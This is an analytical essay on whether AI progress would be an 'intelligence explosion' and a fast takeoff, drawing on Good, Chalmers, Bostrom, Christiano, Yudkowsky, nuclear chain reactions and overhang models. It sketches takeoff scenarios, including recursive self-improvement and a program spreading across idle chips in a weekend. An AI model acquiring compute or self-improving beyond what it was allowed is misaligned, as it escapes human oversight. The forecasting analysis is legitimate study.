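# Is "explosion" the right word for the growth of machine intelligence, and does it imply a fast takeoff?

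## What "intelligence explosion" and "fast takeoff" mean

An intelligence explosion is a large and rapid acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), caused by AI systems doing the work of improving AI. In the usual picture, a machine designs a better machine, which designs an even better one. Takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to AI far beyond it, often called superintelligence, and a fast takeoff is one that takes little calendar time. Many people use "intelligence explosion" and "fast takeoff" interchangeably, but a short takeoff is fast whatever causes it, whereas an intelligence explosion has to be caused by AI improving AI.

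### Good's argument

This use of "explosion" comes from the statistician I. J. Good, who used the word several times before the paper that made it famous. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could have a good enough machine design a better one, and that an "explosion" would clearly follow. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described how this might happen. Engineers would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then, at many times the expense, one with that of a baby, and, for a small percentage more, one with that of the baby Newton. They would then teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. In a note, Good explained that by "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science". He was comparing the pace with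 that of past science, and he gave no figure for the machines themselves.

The argument that later writers quote is from Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper that most of them date to 1965. It is very short:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
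3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. So there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind.

Good added that this machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided the machine is docile enough to tell them how to control it. Many quotations omit this condition, though Vernor Vinge kept it in *Technological Singularity*.

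The step from 3 to 4 needs more reasoning, since one better machine is not yet an explosion. The philosopher Chalmers (2010) supplied it in *The Singularity*. If a machine is more intelligent than people, it is better than they are at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than any that people can design. Since people designed the machine itself, it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor. If every machine does what it is capable of, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

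That is a real but weak conclusion, because the reasoning establishes only that each machine is better than the last, not by how much. Suppose the first machine scores 1 on some scale of ability, the next scores 1.5, and every later gain is half the size of the one before, giving 1.75, 1.875 and so on. Each machine designs a better one, for ever, but none reaches 2. For Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing defender of the explosion idea, the key issue is whether real gains would shrink like this or grow. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* calls the unknown quantity "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra ability a system gains from working to improve its own ability.

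Good's argument also includes no timetable. If each machine is 10 percent better than its predecessor, a hundredfold improvement takes 49 rounds. At one round a year that is about half a century, and at one round a week it is less than a year. Good's four steps hold equally well in either case. A timetable requires a further assumption, and the best-known is what Chalmers calls the speed explosion. Suppose that designers need two years of their own working time to double the speed of computers, and that the designers are programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the total never exceeds four years however many doublings follow. Chalmers says that the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion are logically independent, since machines could gain either speed or intelligence without the other.

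Chalmers also implicitly assumes that a better designer can always produce a better design, which fails once a design is as good as any can be. Good considered this in 1962. He conceded that machines might hit a ceiling and remain "merely fantastically useful" for work such as retrieving information, but he thought it "odds on" that the ceiling did not exist. He offered this as a bet and did not argue for it at any length. Chalmers accepts that physics sets limits and doubts that human brains are anywhere near them. He may well be right, but a distant ceiling only gives growth room to continue and does not make it fast.

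### How big and how fast a rise counts

If Good's argument fixes neither the size nor the speed of the rise in intelligence, we have to decide how large and how fast a rise must be to count as an "explosion". *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (Loosemore and Goertzel, 2011) takes up this question but answers only the part about size. It uses 1H for human-level general intelligence and sets the size of the explosion at 100H to 1,000H, counting from the day a sufficiently qualified AI "turns up for work" at an AI laboratory. At 1,000H, if the entire increase were in speed of thought, a machine scientist could go from high-school physics to the theory of relativity in a day.

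Loosemore and Goertzel set no minimum speed for an intelligence explosion. Even a climb to 1,000H that lasted a century would be "an explosion of sorts", because machines that create more powerful machines would be new in the world. They also compared a first machine that takes five years to double its intelligence with one that takes two months. Going from 1H to 1,000H takes about ten doublings, so at a constant pace the slower machine would need fifty years and the faster one twenty months. They thought a fairly minor difference in the underlying process could separate the two cases. The slower machine might run on unusual, expensive hardware and have cautious owners, while the faster one might be open-source software on ordinary hardware. They recognized that society would experience the two very differently, since governments and companies would have time to adapt to the slower one. Their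 usage suits someone who cares about the mechanism, but because it covers both cases, it is not much help to someone who wants to know how much warning there will be.

Other writers make speed part of the definition. The reference entry on LessWrong, a discussion site where much of this debate took place, requires "fast, consistent returns" on a machine's work to improve itself, and then separates a "hard" takeoff from a "soft" one only by how soon the process reaches its limits. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Tom Davidson and his co-authors, describes a feedback loop in which AI builds better AI, and reserves the word "explosion" for the case in which the loop makes AI progress very fast. In 2010 Chalmers required only the mechanism, but *The Singularity: A Reply*, his answer to 26 commentaries, defines an intelligence explosion as a "rapid increase" to superintelligence.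 Under that definition, a slow increase would not count as an intelligence explosion.

The most recent major definition is also the most usable. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, published on September 28, 2026, describes an acceleration in which years of AI progress fit into months or less. Alan Chan wrote it with a large group of co-authors, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and it cites preliminary evidence that automated research could cause such an acceleration. The definition compares the pace of progress with an earlier pace, so it doesn't require a scale of intelligence that extends beyond humans, which Loosemore and Goertzel admitted does not exist. For instance, four years of progress in four months is a twelvefold acceleration. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses a broader measure, a century of progress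 in a decade across all technology. The GovAI definition doesn't specify how far AI must advance. A twelvefold acceleration that died away after four months would still have delivered four years of progress, but that might not be enough to get from human level to superintelligence.

### Two ways to measure takeoff

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured takeoff speed by the time it takes to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. According to Daniel Kokotajlo's summary for the research group AI Impacts, a slow takeoff takes decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. This definition of "fast" is stricter than the everyday one. A transition of eighteen months would leave legislatures almost no time to act, but it counts as only moderate on Bostrom's scale.

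In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2018) contrasted a breakthrough within a small group ("fast") with a continuous acceleration across the broader economy ("slow"), and he expected the slow kind. He turned the contrast into a test that an outside observer could check, using world output, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling.

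The label "slow" can mislead people new to it, because a takeoff could be slow in Christiano's sense and still be the fastest economic change on record by a wide margin. World output now grows by about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in 23 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of 19 percent a year, about six times the present rate, and the test allows output to double again in the very next year. Kokotajlo applied the same four-to-one rule to estimates of world output going back to prehistory. The Industrial Revolution counted as slow, and he found only two doublings that were too abrupt to qualify. One fell between 4000 and 3000 BC. The other, for which the records are sparse, fell between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture.

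One weakness of the test is that it measures economic growth rather than machine intelligence. Yudkowsky objected that in the future he considers most likely, growth stays at 5 percent a year until a superintelligence abruptly kills everyone, so neither doubling ever happens. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast*, a post on LessWrong, points out that AI could be too small a part of the economy to notice until shortly before it dominates.

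A comment under that post gives a worked example. Suppose AI can replace human labour one for one, so that world output is human output plus AI output, and human output stays at 1. If AI output triples every year, the total first doubles within one year when AI output goes from 1 to 3 and the total from 2 to 4. Over the previous four years, AI output grew from almost nothing to 1, so the total almost doubled, and a little growth in human output would complete that doubling. Takeoff is therefore slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, just as steadily, the total first doubles within one year when AI output goes from an eighth of human output to ten eighths. Over the previous four years the total rose by only about an eighth, so there was no earlier four-year doubling and takeoff is fast.

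In the second case, growth was fast but not discontinuous, because AI output rose tenfold that year, as it had the year before. A discontinuity is a jump far above the earlier trend in a single step. Fast growth and discontinuity are easy to confuse because the best-known dispute on the subject, between Christiano and Yudkowsky in 2021, combined them. The introduction to *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* describes Christiano's side as a continuous ramp without huge jumps and Yudkowsky's as a phase change. Neither description fits someone who expects growth to follow a smooth curve but be over in six months.

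The length of a takeoff also depends on where the measurement starts. In an earlier report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson measured from the point when AI could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, to the point when it could readily automate 100 percent. He chose this period because he thought most of the disagreement was about it. His best guess was that it would last three years and that superintelligence would follow less than a year later. His forecast is therefore a three-year takeoff by his own measure and a takeoff of under a year by Bostrom's.

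### Three properties in one word

People who call the growth of machine intelligence an explosion usually mean three things at once. First, the growth feeds on itself, as AI repeatedly helps to build better AI (recursive self-improvement). Second, it releases something that was already there, as a spark releases the energy in gunpowder. The closest equivalent in AI is an overhang, a gap between how much of a resource people use effectively and how much they could. Third, the growth is sudden. Growth can have some of these properties without the others. For example, money in a savings account at 2 percent interest feeds on itself but takes 35 years to double.

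An intelligence explosion could happen without a fast takeoff. Suppose AI systems take over AI research and progress then runs at ten times its old pace, so a year's worth takes about five weeks. This is an intelligence explosion by the definition of Chan and his co-authors. If human researchers would have needed two hundred years to get from human-level AI to superintelligence, it would now take twenty. Bostrom would call that slow, and it leaves ample time for a four-year doubling of world output to come first. A feedback loop that has to pass through hardware could cause a similar delay. Davidson (2025) expects loops that reach beyond software to start more gradually, though he thinks they could become very fast later.

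A fast takeoff could also happen without an intelligence explosion. Suppose human engineers write a program of human-level ability that needs only a thousandth of their company's chips, and over a weekend they spread it to the idle ones. If the work divides evenly among the chips, the program now thinks a thousand times faster. It has gone from 1H to 1,000H on Loosemore and Goertzel's scale in two days, which is a fast takeoff even by Bostrom's definition. The growth came from idle chips rather than from an AI improving an AI, and it ends when all the chips are in use. A contributor to *Any rebuttals of Christiano and AI Impacts on takeoff speeds* recalls that Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argued that a hardware overhang could produce a hard takeoff.

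Most forecasts combine the ingredients, so it takes some work to see which one is responsible for the speed. In Open Philanthropy's model, Davidson's best-guess inputs gave a takeoff of about 12 years when only human investment drove progress, and about 5 once AI also automated part of the research and the wider economy. The feedback loop cut the time by more than half but did not make the takeoff sudden. The model also produced some takeoffs of under a year, most of which Davidson traced to one of two conditions. Either AI had already automated much of AI research at the start of the measured period, or developers could cross a small remaining gap just by moving a larger share of the world's chips into one training run. The second condition is an example of release and requires no self-improvement. These results come from a single model with very uncertain inputs, but they show why it is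 more useful to ask which assumptions lead to self-feeding growth, release or suddenness than to ask whether there will be an explosion.

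## What makes a physical explosion, and what carries over to AI

A chemical explosion has four parts, and if one of them is missing, nothing explodes.

- Stored energy: the atoms in gunpowder or TNT could form other molecules, mostly hot gases, that hold less energy. The difference comes out as heat and pressure.
- A barrier: the existing bonds have to break before new ones can form, and breaking them takes energy. Without a barrier the material would react as fast as anyone made it, and no store could build up.
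- A trigger: a spark or a detonator pushes a few molecules over the barrier. It supplies only a tiny part of the energy that comes out.
- A reaction that sets off more of itself: heat or shock from the first molecules pushes their neighbours over the barrier too.

The amount of energy a material stores does not determine how fast it releases that energy. A kilogram of dry wood releases about four times as much energy as a kilogram of TNT. Even TNT usually just burns if it is lit in the open, but if a detonator sends a shock wave through it, the reaction travels at about seven kilometres a second.

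The reaction also has to spread well enough to keep going. In damp gunpowder, the water absorbs so much heat that each burning grain lights, on average, fewer than one other grain, and the fire dies out near the spark. Nuclear physicists call this kind of average k.

### Critical mass and k

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus (fission), two or three new neutrons fly out. Some escape from the material, some end up in atoms that do not split, and some cause further fissions. The number k is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. If one generation has N₀ fissions, then n generations later there are

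Nₙ = N₀kⁿ

In a chain reaction, k is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. A reaction that starts with 1,000 fissions falls to about 5 after fifty generations if k is 0.9, but grows to about 117,000 if k is 1.1. A larger lump of uranium has a higher k because neutrons have further to travel before they reach the surface, so a smaller share escapes. The critical mass is the amount of uranium at which k reaches 1.

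Uranium nuclei also occasionally split on their own, so some fission occurs even in a pile below critical mass. Each spontaneous fission starts a chain that averages 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) fissions, which is 10 at k = 0.9 and 1,000 at k = 0.999. The fission rate therefore rises steeply as k approaches 1, but for any fixed k below 1 it eventually levels off.

### Fermi's pile

Yudkowsky's standard illustration is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium that the physicist Enrico Fermi and his team built in a squash court at the University of Chicago in 1942. On December 2 they drew a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile in steps. After each step the radiation rose and then levelled off. At 3:25 p.m. Fermi ordered the rod out another foot and announced that this time the radiation would keep climbing. According to Yudkowsky, the neutron multiplication factor, k, was 1.0006,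 and the radiation doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down twenty-eight minutes later.

These figures are consistent. At k = 1.0006 the number of fissions doubles in about 1,156 generations, so if a doubling took two minutes, a generation lasted about a tenth of a second. Most neutrons in a graphite pile cause their next fission within about a thousandth of a second, but about 0.6 percent are "delayed" because they come from fission fragments that take seconds to decay. Their average delay of about thirteen seconds adds nearly a tenth of a second to the average for all neutrons. Twenty-eight minutes is fourteen doublings, which agrees with the 16,000-fold rise in *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Even after that rise, the pile produced only about half a watt, according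 to the US Government's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (the Smyth Report).

If each generation took a millisecond, the level would double in about 1.2 seconds at the same k, and the whole 16,000-fold rise would take sixteen seconds. Yudkowsky gives a tenth of a second for this doubling, but that would need generations of less than a tenth of a millisecond, which is too short for a graphite pile. He is still right that whether the reaction grows depends only on whether k is above 1, while its speed depends heavily on the generation time.

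A higher k also speeds up the reaction, but by less than shorter generations do. Yudkowsky puts k at about 2.3 for a bomb, which cuts the doubling time from 1,156 generations to just under one. Each generation shrinks from a tenth of a second to roughly ten billionths of a second, a factor of ten million.

Physicists at Los Alamos produced the fast kind of growth under controlled conditions. *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction* (Baker, Bistline and colleagues, 1945) describes dropping a slug of enriched uranium through a hole in a larger assembly. For about a hundredth of a second, k was above 1 even without the delayed neutrons. The number of neutrons rose by a factor of up to a trillion, or forty doublings, and the reaction died away as the slug continued through the hole.

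### Threshold and warning

Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) stresses how differently a nuclear pile behaves at k = 0.9994 and at k = 1.0006, although one more layer of bricks could take it from one to the other. The difference takes time to appear. Suppose each generation lasts a tenth of a second and spontaneous fission starts one new chain in each. After ten seconds, the pile at 0.9994 has 97 fissions per generation and the pile at 1.0006 has 103. After twenty-eight minutes, the first has leveled off at about 1,670 and the second has passed 39 million. A tiny change in k greatly changes where the process ends up, but the growth over time is smooth.

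In 2021, Christiano argued that merely very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI. Yudkowsky used the pile again in his reply, saying that an almost-critical pile had also existed "one hour earlier". The gap was more like five minutes, since Atomic Archive's *Time Out for Lunch* says the radiation levelled off for the last time after the control rod was pulled at 3:20. Yudkowsky's point is a good reply to anyone who expects a near-miss to have nearly the same effect as a success.

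The near-misses did, however, warn people who knew what to measure. As the pile grew, Fermi's team took regular readings and plotted, in effect, the inverse of the radiation level against the number of layers, with a correction for the pile's size. The line sloped down towards zero, and by extending it to zero they could predict which layer would make the pile critical. They needed this check because tests on the separate lattices had underestimated k. According to the US Government's report, the pile went critical at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates called for.

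### Two nuclear discontinuities

Nuclear weapons are also a case of abrupt technological progress, which is easy to confuse with the behaviour of a nuclear pile. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT. By 1945 the best one was 4,500 times as powerful, and by 1960 it was 5 million times as powerful. In *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, written for AI Impacts, Grace (2015) points out that Yudkowsky's analogy concerns a single pile, which goes from nearly inert to highly reactive as it passes critical mass, and not this jump between weapons. Explosive power jumped because weapon makers switched from chemical to nuclear energy, two natural sources of very different size with nothing in between. Chemical explosives had chain reactions too, so chain reactions don't explain why the new weapons were so much stronger.

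Grace considers whether nobody built weak nuclear weapons first because a bomb needs a critical mass to work at all, but the history does not support this. Nobody knew that concentrating uranium mattered until fission was discovered in 1938, less than seven years before the first nuclear test. Even if nuclear weapons had grown stronger gradually over those years, explosives would still have made about a thousand years of progress at the old rate. Anyone who expects AI to jump because bombs did therefore needs a reason beyond the physics of nuclear chain reactions to think that AI has an untapped source of progress that large.

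### From uranium to AI

Turing compared minds to atomic piles before Good wrote of an "explosion". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he likened an idea to a neutron entering a pile. He thought most human minds were subcritical, meaning that an idea presented to them produces, on average, less than one idea in reply, while a few were supercritical and could turn one idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be supercritical too, but he called the passage one of his "recitations tending to produce belief" and did not claim it was a convincing argument. His question was about producing ideas rather than self-improvement, and a mind can produce many ideas without becoming more capable.

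In Yudkowsky's version, improvements to the AI itself are what multiply, and k is the average number of further improvements each one leads to. He too says he is not arguing by analogy, and he mainly uses k to sort other people's views. If k is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". If it is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the growth of the whole economy, which he calls "combustion". He reserves "explosion" for a k well above 1 with quick returns.

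In AI, the counterpart of stored energy is room for improvement, such as the extra capability that better software could get out of existing chips. Fermi's team could weigh its fuel, which included 12,400 pounds of uranium metal, but nobody can measure how much improvement remains to be found in AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that intelligence itself has no agreed measure. Physicists have also misjudged their fuel. In the Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954, the designers counted on one form of lithium to react and assumed another was inert. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* recounts that the other form reacted too, and the yield was three times what they expected.

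The barrier and the trigger are harder to match to anything in AI. Gunpowder can sit unchanged for years until a spark reaches it, but researchers are already finding improvements to AI. If anything holds back the remaining improvements, it may be a shortage of skilled research work, and the trigger would then be an AI that can do that work. But if AI takes over that work one task at a time, there may be no single trigger.

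A pile with spontaneous fission is a closer match to AI progress than gunpowder is. Improvements by human researchers correspond to the spontaneous fissions, and k is the average number of further improvements that AI finds as a result of each improvement. Even if k is below 1, each human improvement eventually leads to 1/(1 − k) improvements in all. At k = 0.5, progress is twice as fast as it would be without AI. At k = 0.92, it is about twelve times as fast, which is enough for an intelligence explosion by Chan et al.'s definition. Their definition therefore doesn't require AI to reach critical mass, and at k = 0.92 the process would still die out if the humans stopped working.

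This model treats k as fixed, which is roughly right for uranium over a short run because one fission is much like another. Discoveries vary much more. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky concedes that nobody can repeatedly apply the same software improvement to the same line of code, so k for AI could only be an average over very different steps. That average may fall if people and machines find the easy improvements first. If k starts at 1.5 and drops by 10% with every generation, activity grows for four generations, peaks at 2.7 times its starting level and then declines.

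On the other hand, k might rise, because a better AI may also be a better AI researcher. Yudkowsky adds that a rational agent looks for ways around an obstacle, whereas uranium bricks do not push the control rod back out. Which of these effects is stronger depends on how quickly research gets harder compared with how quickly the researchers improve, and nuclear physics does not help to settle that.

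Reactors also show that a chain reaction can be slow. With a rod one centimetre past the critical position, the reaction in Fermi's pile took about four hours to double in intensity. Delayed neutrons made this possible, and Baker and colleagues credit them with making reactors easy to control. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* emphasises how thin the margin is. If k exceeds its critical value by about 0.65 percent, the reaction can sustain itself without the delayed neutrons, and the prompt neutrons alone determine how long each generation takes.

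The margin is that thin because so few of uranium's neutrons are delayed. In AI, the delayed neutrons would correspond to improvements that have to wait for something slow, such as a chip factory, which is Yudkowsky's example. He calls an AI "prompt critical" if it can keep improving quickly without waiting for one. If 40 percent of improvements had to wait, k could reach 1.67 before the rest could sustain the growth alone. If almost none had to wait, the margin would be as thin as uranium's, or thinner.

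According to the US Government's report, k was 1.0006 with every absorber removed, so pulling the rod out further could not have made Fermi's pile explode. *The Tale* credits him with knowing not to pull it further, but the pile was safe because the team had added only one more layer of bricks after it reached critical size. They could do that because they had tracked k as they built. AI developers have no comparable way to tell how close they are to a threshold, and *The Tale* is right that nobody understands AI nearly as well as Fermi understood his pile.

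## Growth when a resource is used far below its limit

The size of an overhang doesn't determine how fast it is released, just as the amount of energy in wood or TNT doesn't determine how fast it burns or explodes. If developers use only a thousandth of some resource, such as the world's chips, their use can grow a thousandfold, but that growth could take a weekend or a century.

The simplest model of growth towards a limit makes the point precise. Let U be the amount of the resource in use, K the limit, and g the rate at which use grows when there is plenty of room. Then

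dU/dt = gU(1 − U/K)

This is the logistic equation, which biologists apply to a population filling its habitat. The term in brackets is the share of the resource still unused. When U is 0.1 percent of K, that share is 0.999, so use grows almost exponentially, at 99.9 percent of the full rate g. At half the limit, use grows at half of g, and at the limit it stops growing.

The ratio of used to unused resource, U/(K − U), grows exponentially at rate g throughout the rise, so it can be used to calculate how long the rise takes. The ratio is 1 to 999 when use is at 0.1 percent of the limit and 1 to 1 when use is at 50 percent, so getting from one to the other takes about ten doublings of the ratio. If use initially doubles every month, it reaches half the limit in about ten months. If it initially doubles every year, it takes about ten years. The gap between initial use and the limit is the same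 in both cases and determines how far use can rise, but the speed of the rise depends on g.

At a fixed g, a larger gap makes the rise longer. If use starts at 0.001 percent of the limit instead of 0.1 percent, initial growth is hardly any faster, because the unused share is 0.99999 instead of 0.999. Reaching half the limit then takes about 17 doublings.

A higher limit does make growth steeper in absolute terms. The monthly increase peaks at gK/4, when use reaches half the limit, so a limit ten times higher makes the peak increase ten times larger. Someone who counts chips will see a long flat stretch and then a steep climb. If use starts at 0.1 percent of the limit and initially doubles every month, it reaches 3 percent after five months and 50 percent after ten. The climb may well surprise people, even though the percentage growth rate has been falling since the start.

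The model's weak point is that g doesn't depend on the gap. If idle chips could earn their owners a fortune, companies would work harder to use them, and g would rise. A larger gap can therefore speed up growth by increasing the potential profit and the effort companies make, but the strength of this effect could be quite different for chips, data and software.

### When software is the bottleneck

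The logistic model has only one resource, whereas AI needs at least computing hardware and software. A hardware overhang usually arises because the software can't make good use of the hardware. In the extreme case, output is the smaller of what the hardware allows and what the software allows.

Suppose compute allows an output of 100 and software allows 1. Output is then 1, and buying more chips doesn't change it. If software doubles every year, output also doubles every year until it reaches 100, after six or seven years, when compute becomes the bottleneck. The spare compute lets output keep growing but doesn't speed it up, so output jumps only if software does.

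If software does jump, the amount of unused compute greatly affects how much output grows. If a discovery takes software from 1 to 1,000 overnight and compute allows an output of 100, output rises from 1 to 100, but it would only have doubled if compute had allowed 2. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, which sets out part of a model of disagreements about AI risk, likewise treats an overhang as greatly enlarging a jump that something else causes. In its model, an overhang isn't sufficient for a discontinuity, because developers might use it up gradually as AI approaches human level.

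Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman drew the stronger conclusion, in a 2010 talk that Sandberg summarised in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), that an early intelligence explosion would be gentler and a late one very sharp. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will need about as much computing power as its developers can afford. They can't run many extra copies, so at first an explosion can go no faster than hardware grows. If software is the bottleneck, hardware keeps improving until the software arrives. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months and the software arrives 15 years late, the money that would have run one copy will run about a thousand. Sandberg concluded that it was hard to argue coherently for an explosion that was late but smooth.

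The bottleneck model can be used to argue that growth could be smooth even after hardware has run far ahead of software. If hardware runs ahead for fifteen years and software catches up over the next ten, with AI systems using a little more of the hardware at each stage, output rises late but smoothly, despite the enormous gap. To rule this out, Sandberg has to assume that human-level software arrives more or less complete, after a long period in which no other software could use the hardware well. He expected software progress to be slow and intermittent because AI seemed to depend on rare insights that extra people can't hurry, so 10,000 researchers working for one year would probably not beat 1,000 working for ten. But each of those insights might still add only a little, in which case growth could still be smooth.

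Taking the smaller of two numbers also ignores the fact that hardware can often make up for poor software. When it can, a large hardware overhang is less likely to build up. In *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, Ben Hoffman considers an AI whose ability depends on the product of its software and its hardware, each raised to some power. If the powers are equal, the AI improves fastest by putting half its effort into better software and half into earning money for hardware. Such a project would buy cheap hardware long before its software was good. Real AI development probably lies somewhere between Hoffman's model and the strict bottleneck.

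### What a sudden rise requires

An overhang leads to a sudden rise in capability only under some further assumptions:

- Below some threshold of ability, AI can make little or no use of the resource.
- Above the threshold, uptake is quick.
- Capability responds strongly to the resource.

The earlier example of a human-level program that spreads to a company's idle chips over a weekend assumed all of these conditions. If a program nine-tenths as good had already been running on those chips for a year, the new one would add only about 11 percent. If the chips belonged to other companies and the program's share of them doubled every year, the thousandfold rise would take ten years. And if research output grew only with the square root of the number of copies, a thousand copies would do about 32 times the work of one. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* makes this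 square-root assumption, on the grounds that copies of the same researcher will partly duplicate one another's work, and describes these diminishing returns as small.

Capability might also respond far more strongly to compute than the usual measurements suggest. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* gives a deliberately cartoonish example in which ten times the compute takes a language model from 99 to 99.9 percent accuracy on a test. Errors fall tenfold, in line with the earlier trend, but the better model can plan a year ahead and run a company, while the other can plan only a day ahead and do little more than write news articles. Usefulness would then jump while accuracy stayed on trend, and most of the evidence about how AI improves with compute comes from measures like accuracy. A steady increase in compute past the right point would be enough to cause the jump, without any overhang.

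### Bostrom's formula

The best-known case for a fast takeoff that relies partly on overhangs is in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Its chapter on takeoff speed starts from the formula

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort that goes into improving the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom calls the formula "merely qualitative", since he has no units for intelligence, effort or recalcitrance. In the formula, an overhang lowers recalcitrance, because an improvement takes little effort when the resource it needs is already available.

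The logistic model is the special case of this formula in which optimization power is proportional to current use, U, and recalcitrance is proportional to 1/(1 − U/K), where K is the limit. Recalcitrance is close to its minimum when use is far below the limit, twice the minimum at half the limit, and a hundred times the minimum at 99 percent. A larger overhang keeps recalcitrance low for longer but barely reduces its starting value. Bostrom therefore needs separate reasons to think the resource is easy to use, and he offers several.

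Hardware can grow quickly in this situation because computers are for sale. If the first human-level AI runs on a personal computer, its owners can buy thousands of times more computing power for about a million dollars. If it already needs a supercomputer, the same increase costs far more. Bostrom thinks that purchases might add several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) of computing power and custom chips another one or two, whereas building new factories normally takes years.

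He also describes a content overhang, meaning knowledge already written down that a machine could absorb. He imagines an AI that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old but at machine speed. It is roughly at human level overall, because it knows much less than an adult but thinks much faster. Within a few weeks it masters everything in the Library of Congress and becomes at least weakly superintelligent. It does not need to improve its own design to do this. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, likewise list computing overhang and recursive self-improvement as separate reasons why the shift from human to machine control could be sudden.

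One of Bostrom's examples for algorithms is an AI with two parts, a set of specialised techniques and a general reasoner. The system always uses whichever part gives the better answer. Suppose the specialised part's performance stays at 100 while the general reasoner's starts at 1 and doubles every month. For more than six months the system's performance is flat, and its designers seem to be making no progress. Then the general reasoner overtakes the specialised part, and the whole system's performance starts to double every month.

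This is a good reason not to trust a flat curve, but it isn't an example of a jump, because performance passes smoothly through 100 and only its growth rate changes abruptly. The general part was also never hard to improve, and anyone who tested it separately would have seen the change coming. A participant in *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's discussion of the chapter, similarly objects that two of Bostrom's three arguments about algorithms are reasons people might mistake low recalcitrance for high, not reasons it would be low. The third is that a single missing insight could hold everything up.

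The formula is compatible with almost any outcome. Hoffman considers the case where the AI supplies all the effort, so optimization power grows in proportion to intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance halves whenever intelligence doubles, intelligence becomes infinite in finite time. If recalcitrance doubles whenever intelligence doubles, intelligence grows linearly. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2017) adds a constant contribution from human researchers and finds that rising recalcitrance still leads to linear growth in the long run.

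Benthall wrongly claims that Bostrom doesn't mention rising recalcitrance. Bostrom says it often rises as people use up the easy improvements, but that takeoff could still be fast if the rise is moderate and effort grows quickly enough. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group, defends Bostrom in *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, saying he meant his equations "for illustration only". That is fair, but it means the case for a fast takeoff has to rest on evidence about effort and recalcitrance, which the equations don't provide.

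### Overhangs as pools that drain

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* quantifies several overhangs at once. It models three pools of possible AI improvement, in investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency, each measured in orders of magnitude. The investment pool, for example, holds four orders of magnitude, so spending could grow 10,000-fold. Each year, developers use up a certain percentage of what remains in each pool. Takeoff starts when total capability reaches a fixed level and ends when the pools are empty.

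In this model, a larger gap means faster growth. Suppose developers close half of the remaining gap, measured in orders of magnitude, each year. A gap of two orders of magnitude then shrinks by one in the first year, a tenfold improvement, while a gap of eight shrinks by four, a 10,000-fold improvement. Both gaps halve in the same time, whereas in the logistic model the larger gap would take longer to close.

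The two models give different results because they assume different drivers of uptake. In the logistic model, the amount already in use drives uptake, as when the income from this year's chips pays for next year's. In the pool model, the amount left drives it, as when researchers find improvements more quickly because there are more to find. The pool model seems better suited to software than to hardware, because a company with room to increase its spending 10,000-fold doesn't build its next data centre any sooner than one with room for a hundredfold increase.

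In this model, takeoff is sudden because of an assumption about automated research, not because the pools are large. The size of the pools determines how much there is for that research to find. Before takeoff, developers use up about 3.7 percent of each remaining pool per year. Once takeoff starts, the model multiplies this rate by 100 to represent AI taking over most cognitive work, then divides it by a delay that differs between resources, with a further adjustment for software. The post acknowledges that the factor of 100 is arbitrary.

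The model is mainly meant for comparing policies. Surprisingly, if developers use up the investment pool three times as fast before takeoff, the maximum speed of takeoff rises from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude a year. Takeoff starts at a fixed level of capability, so if more of that capability comes from spending, less has come from software, and more of the software pool remains. The software pool is also the one that drains fastest. A larger budget also buys a larger training computer, which can run more AI researchers once training ends. When the model includes this effect, the same change in spending raises the maximum from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude a year. The post warns that these speeds are much more illustrative than predictive.

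A commenter on the post questions whether the investment pool has a fixed size. World spending on AI chips doubles every couple of years, so a developer who waits will find a larger pool. Spending rapidly now would leave the pool less time to grow, so the model underestimates the benefits of spending early. Similarly, in the logistic model, the gap between use and the limit K never closes if K grows as fast as use does.

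### Would a slightly worse AI have used it first?

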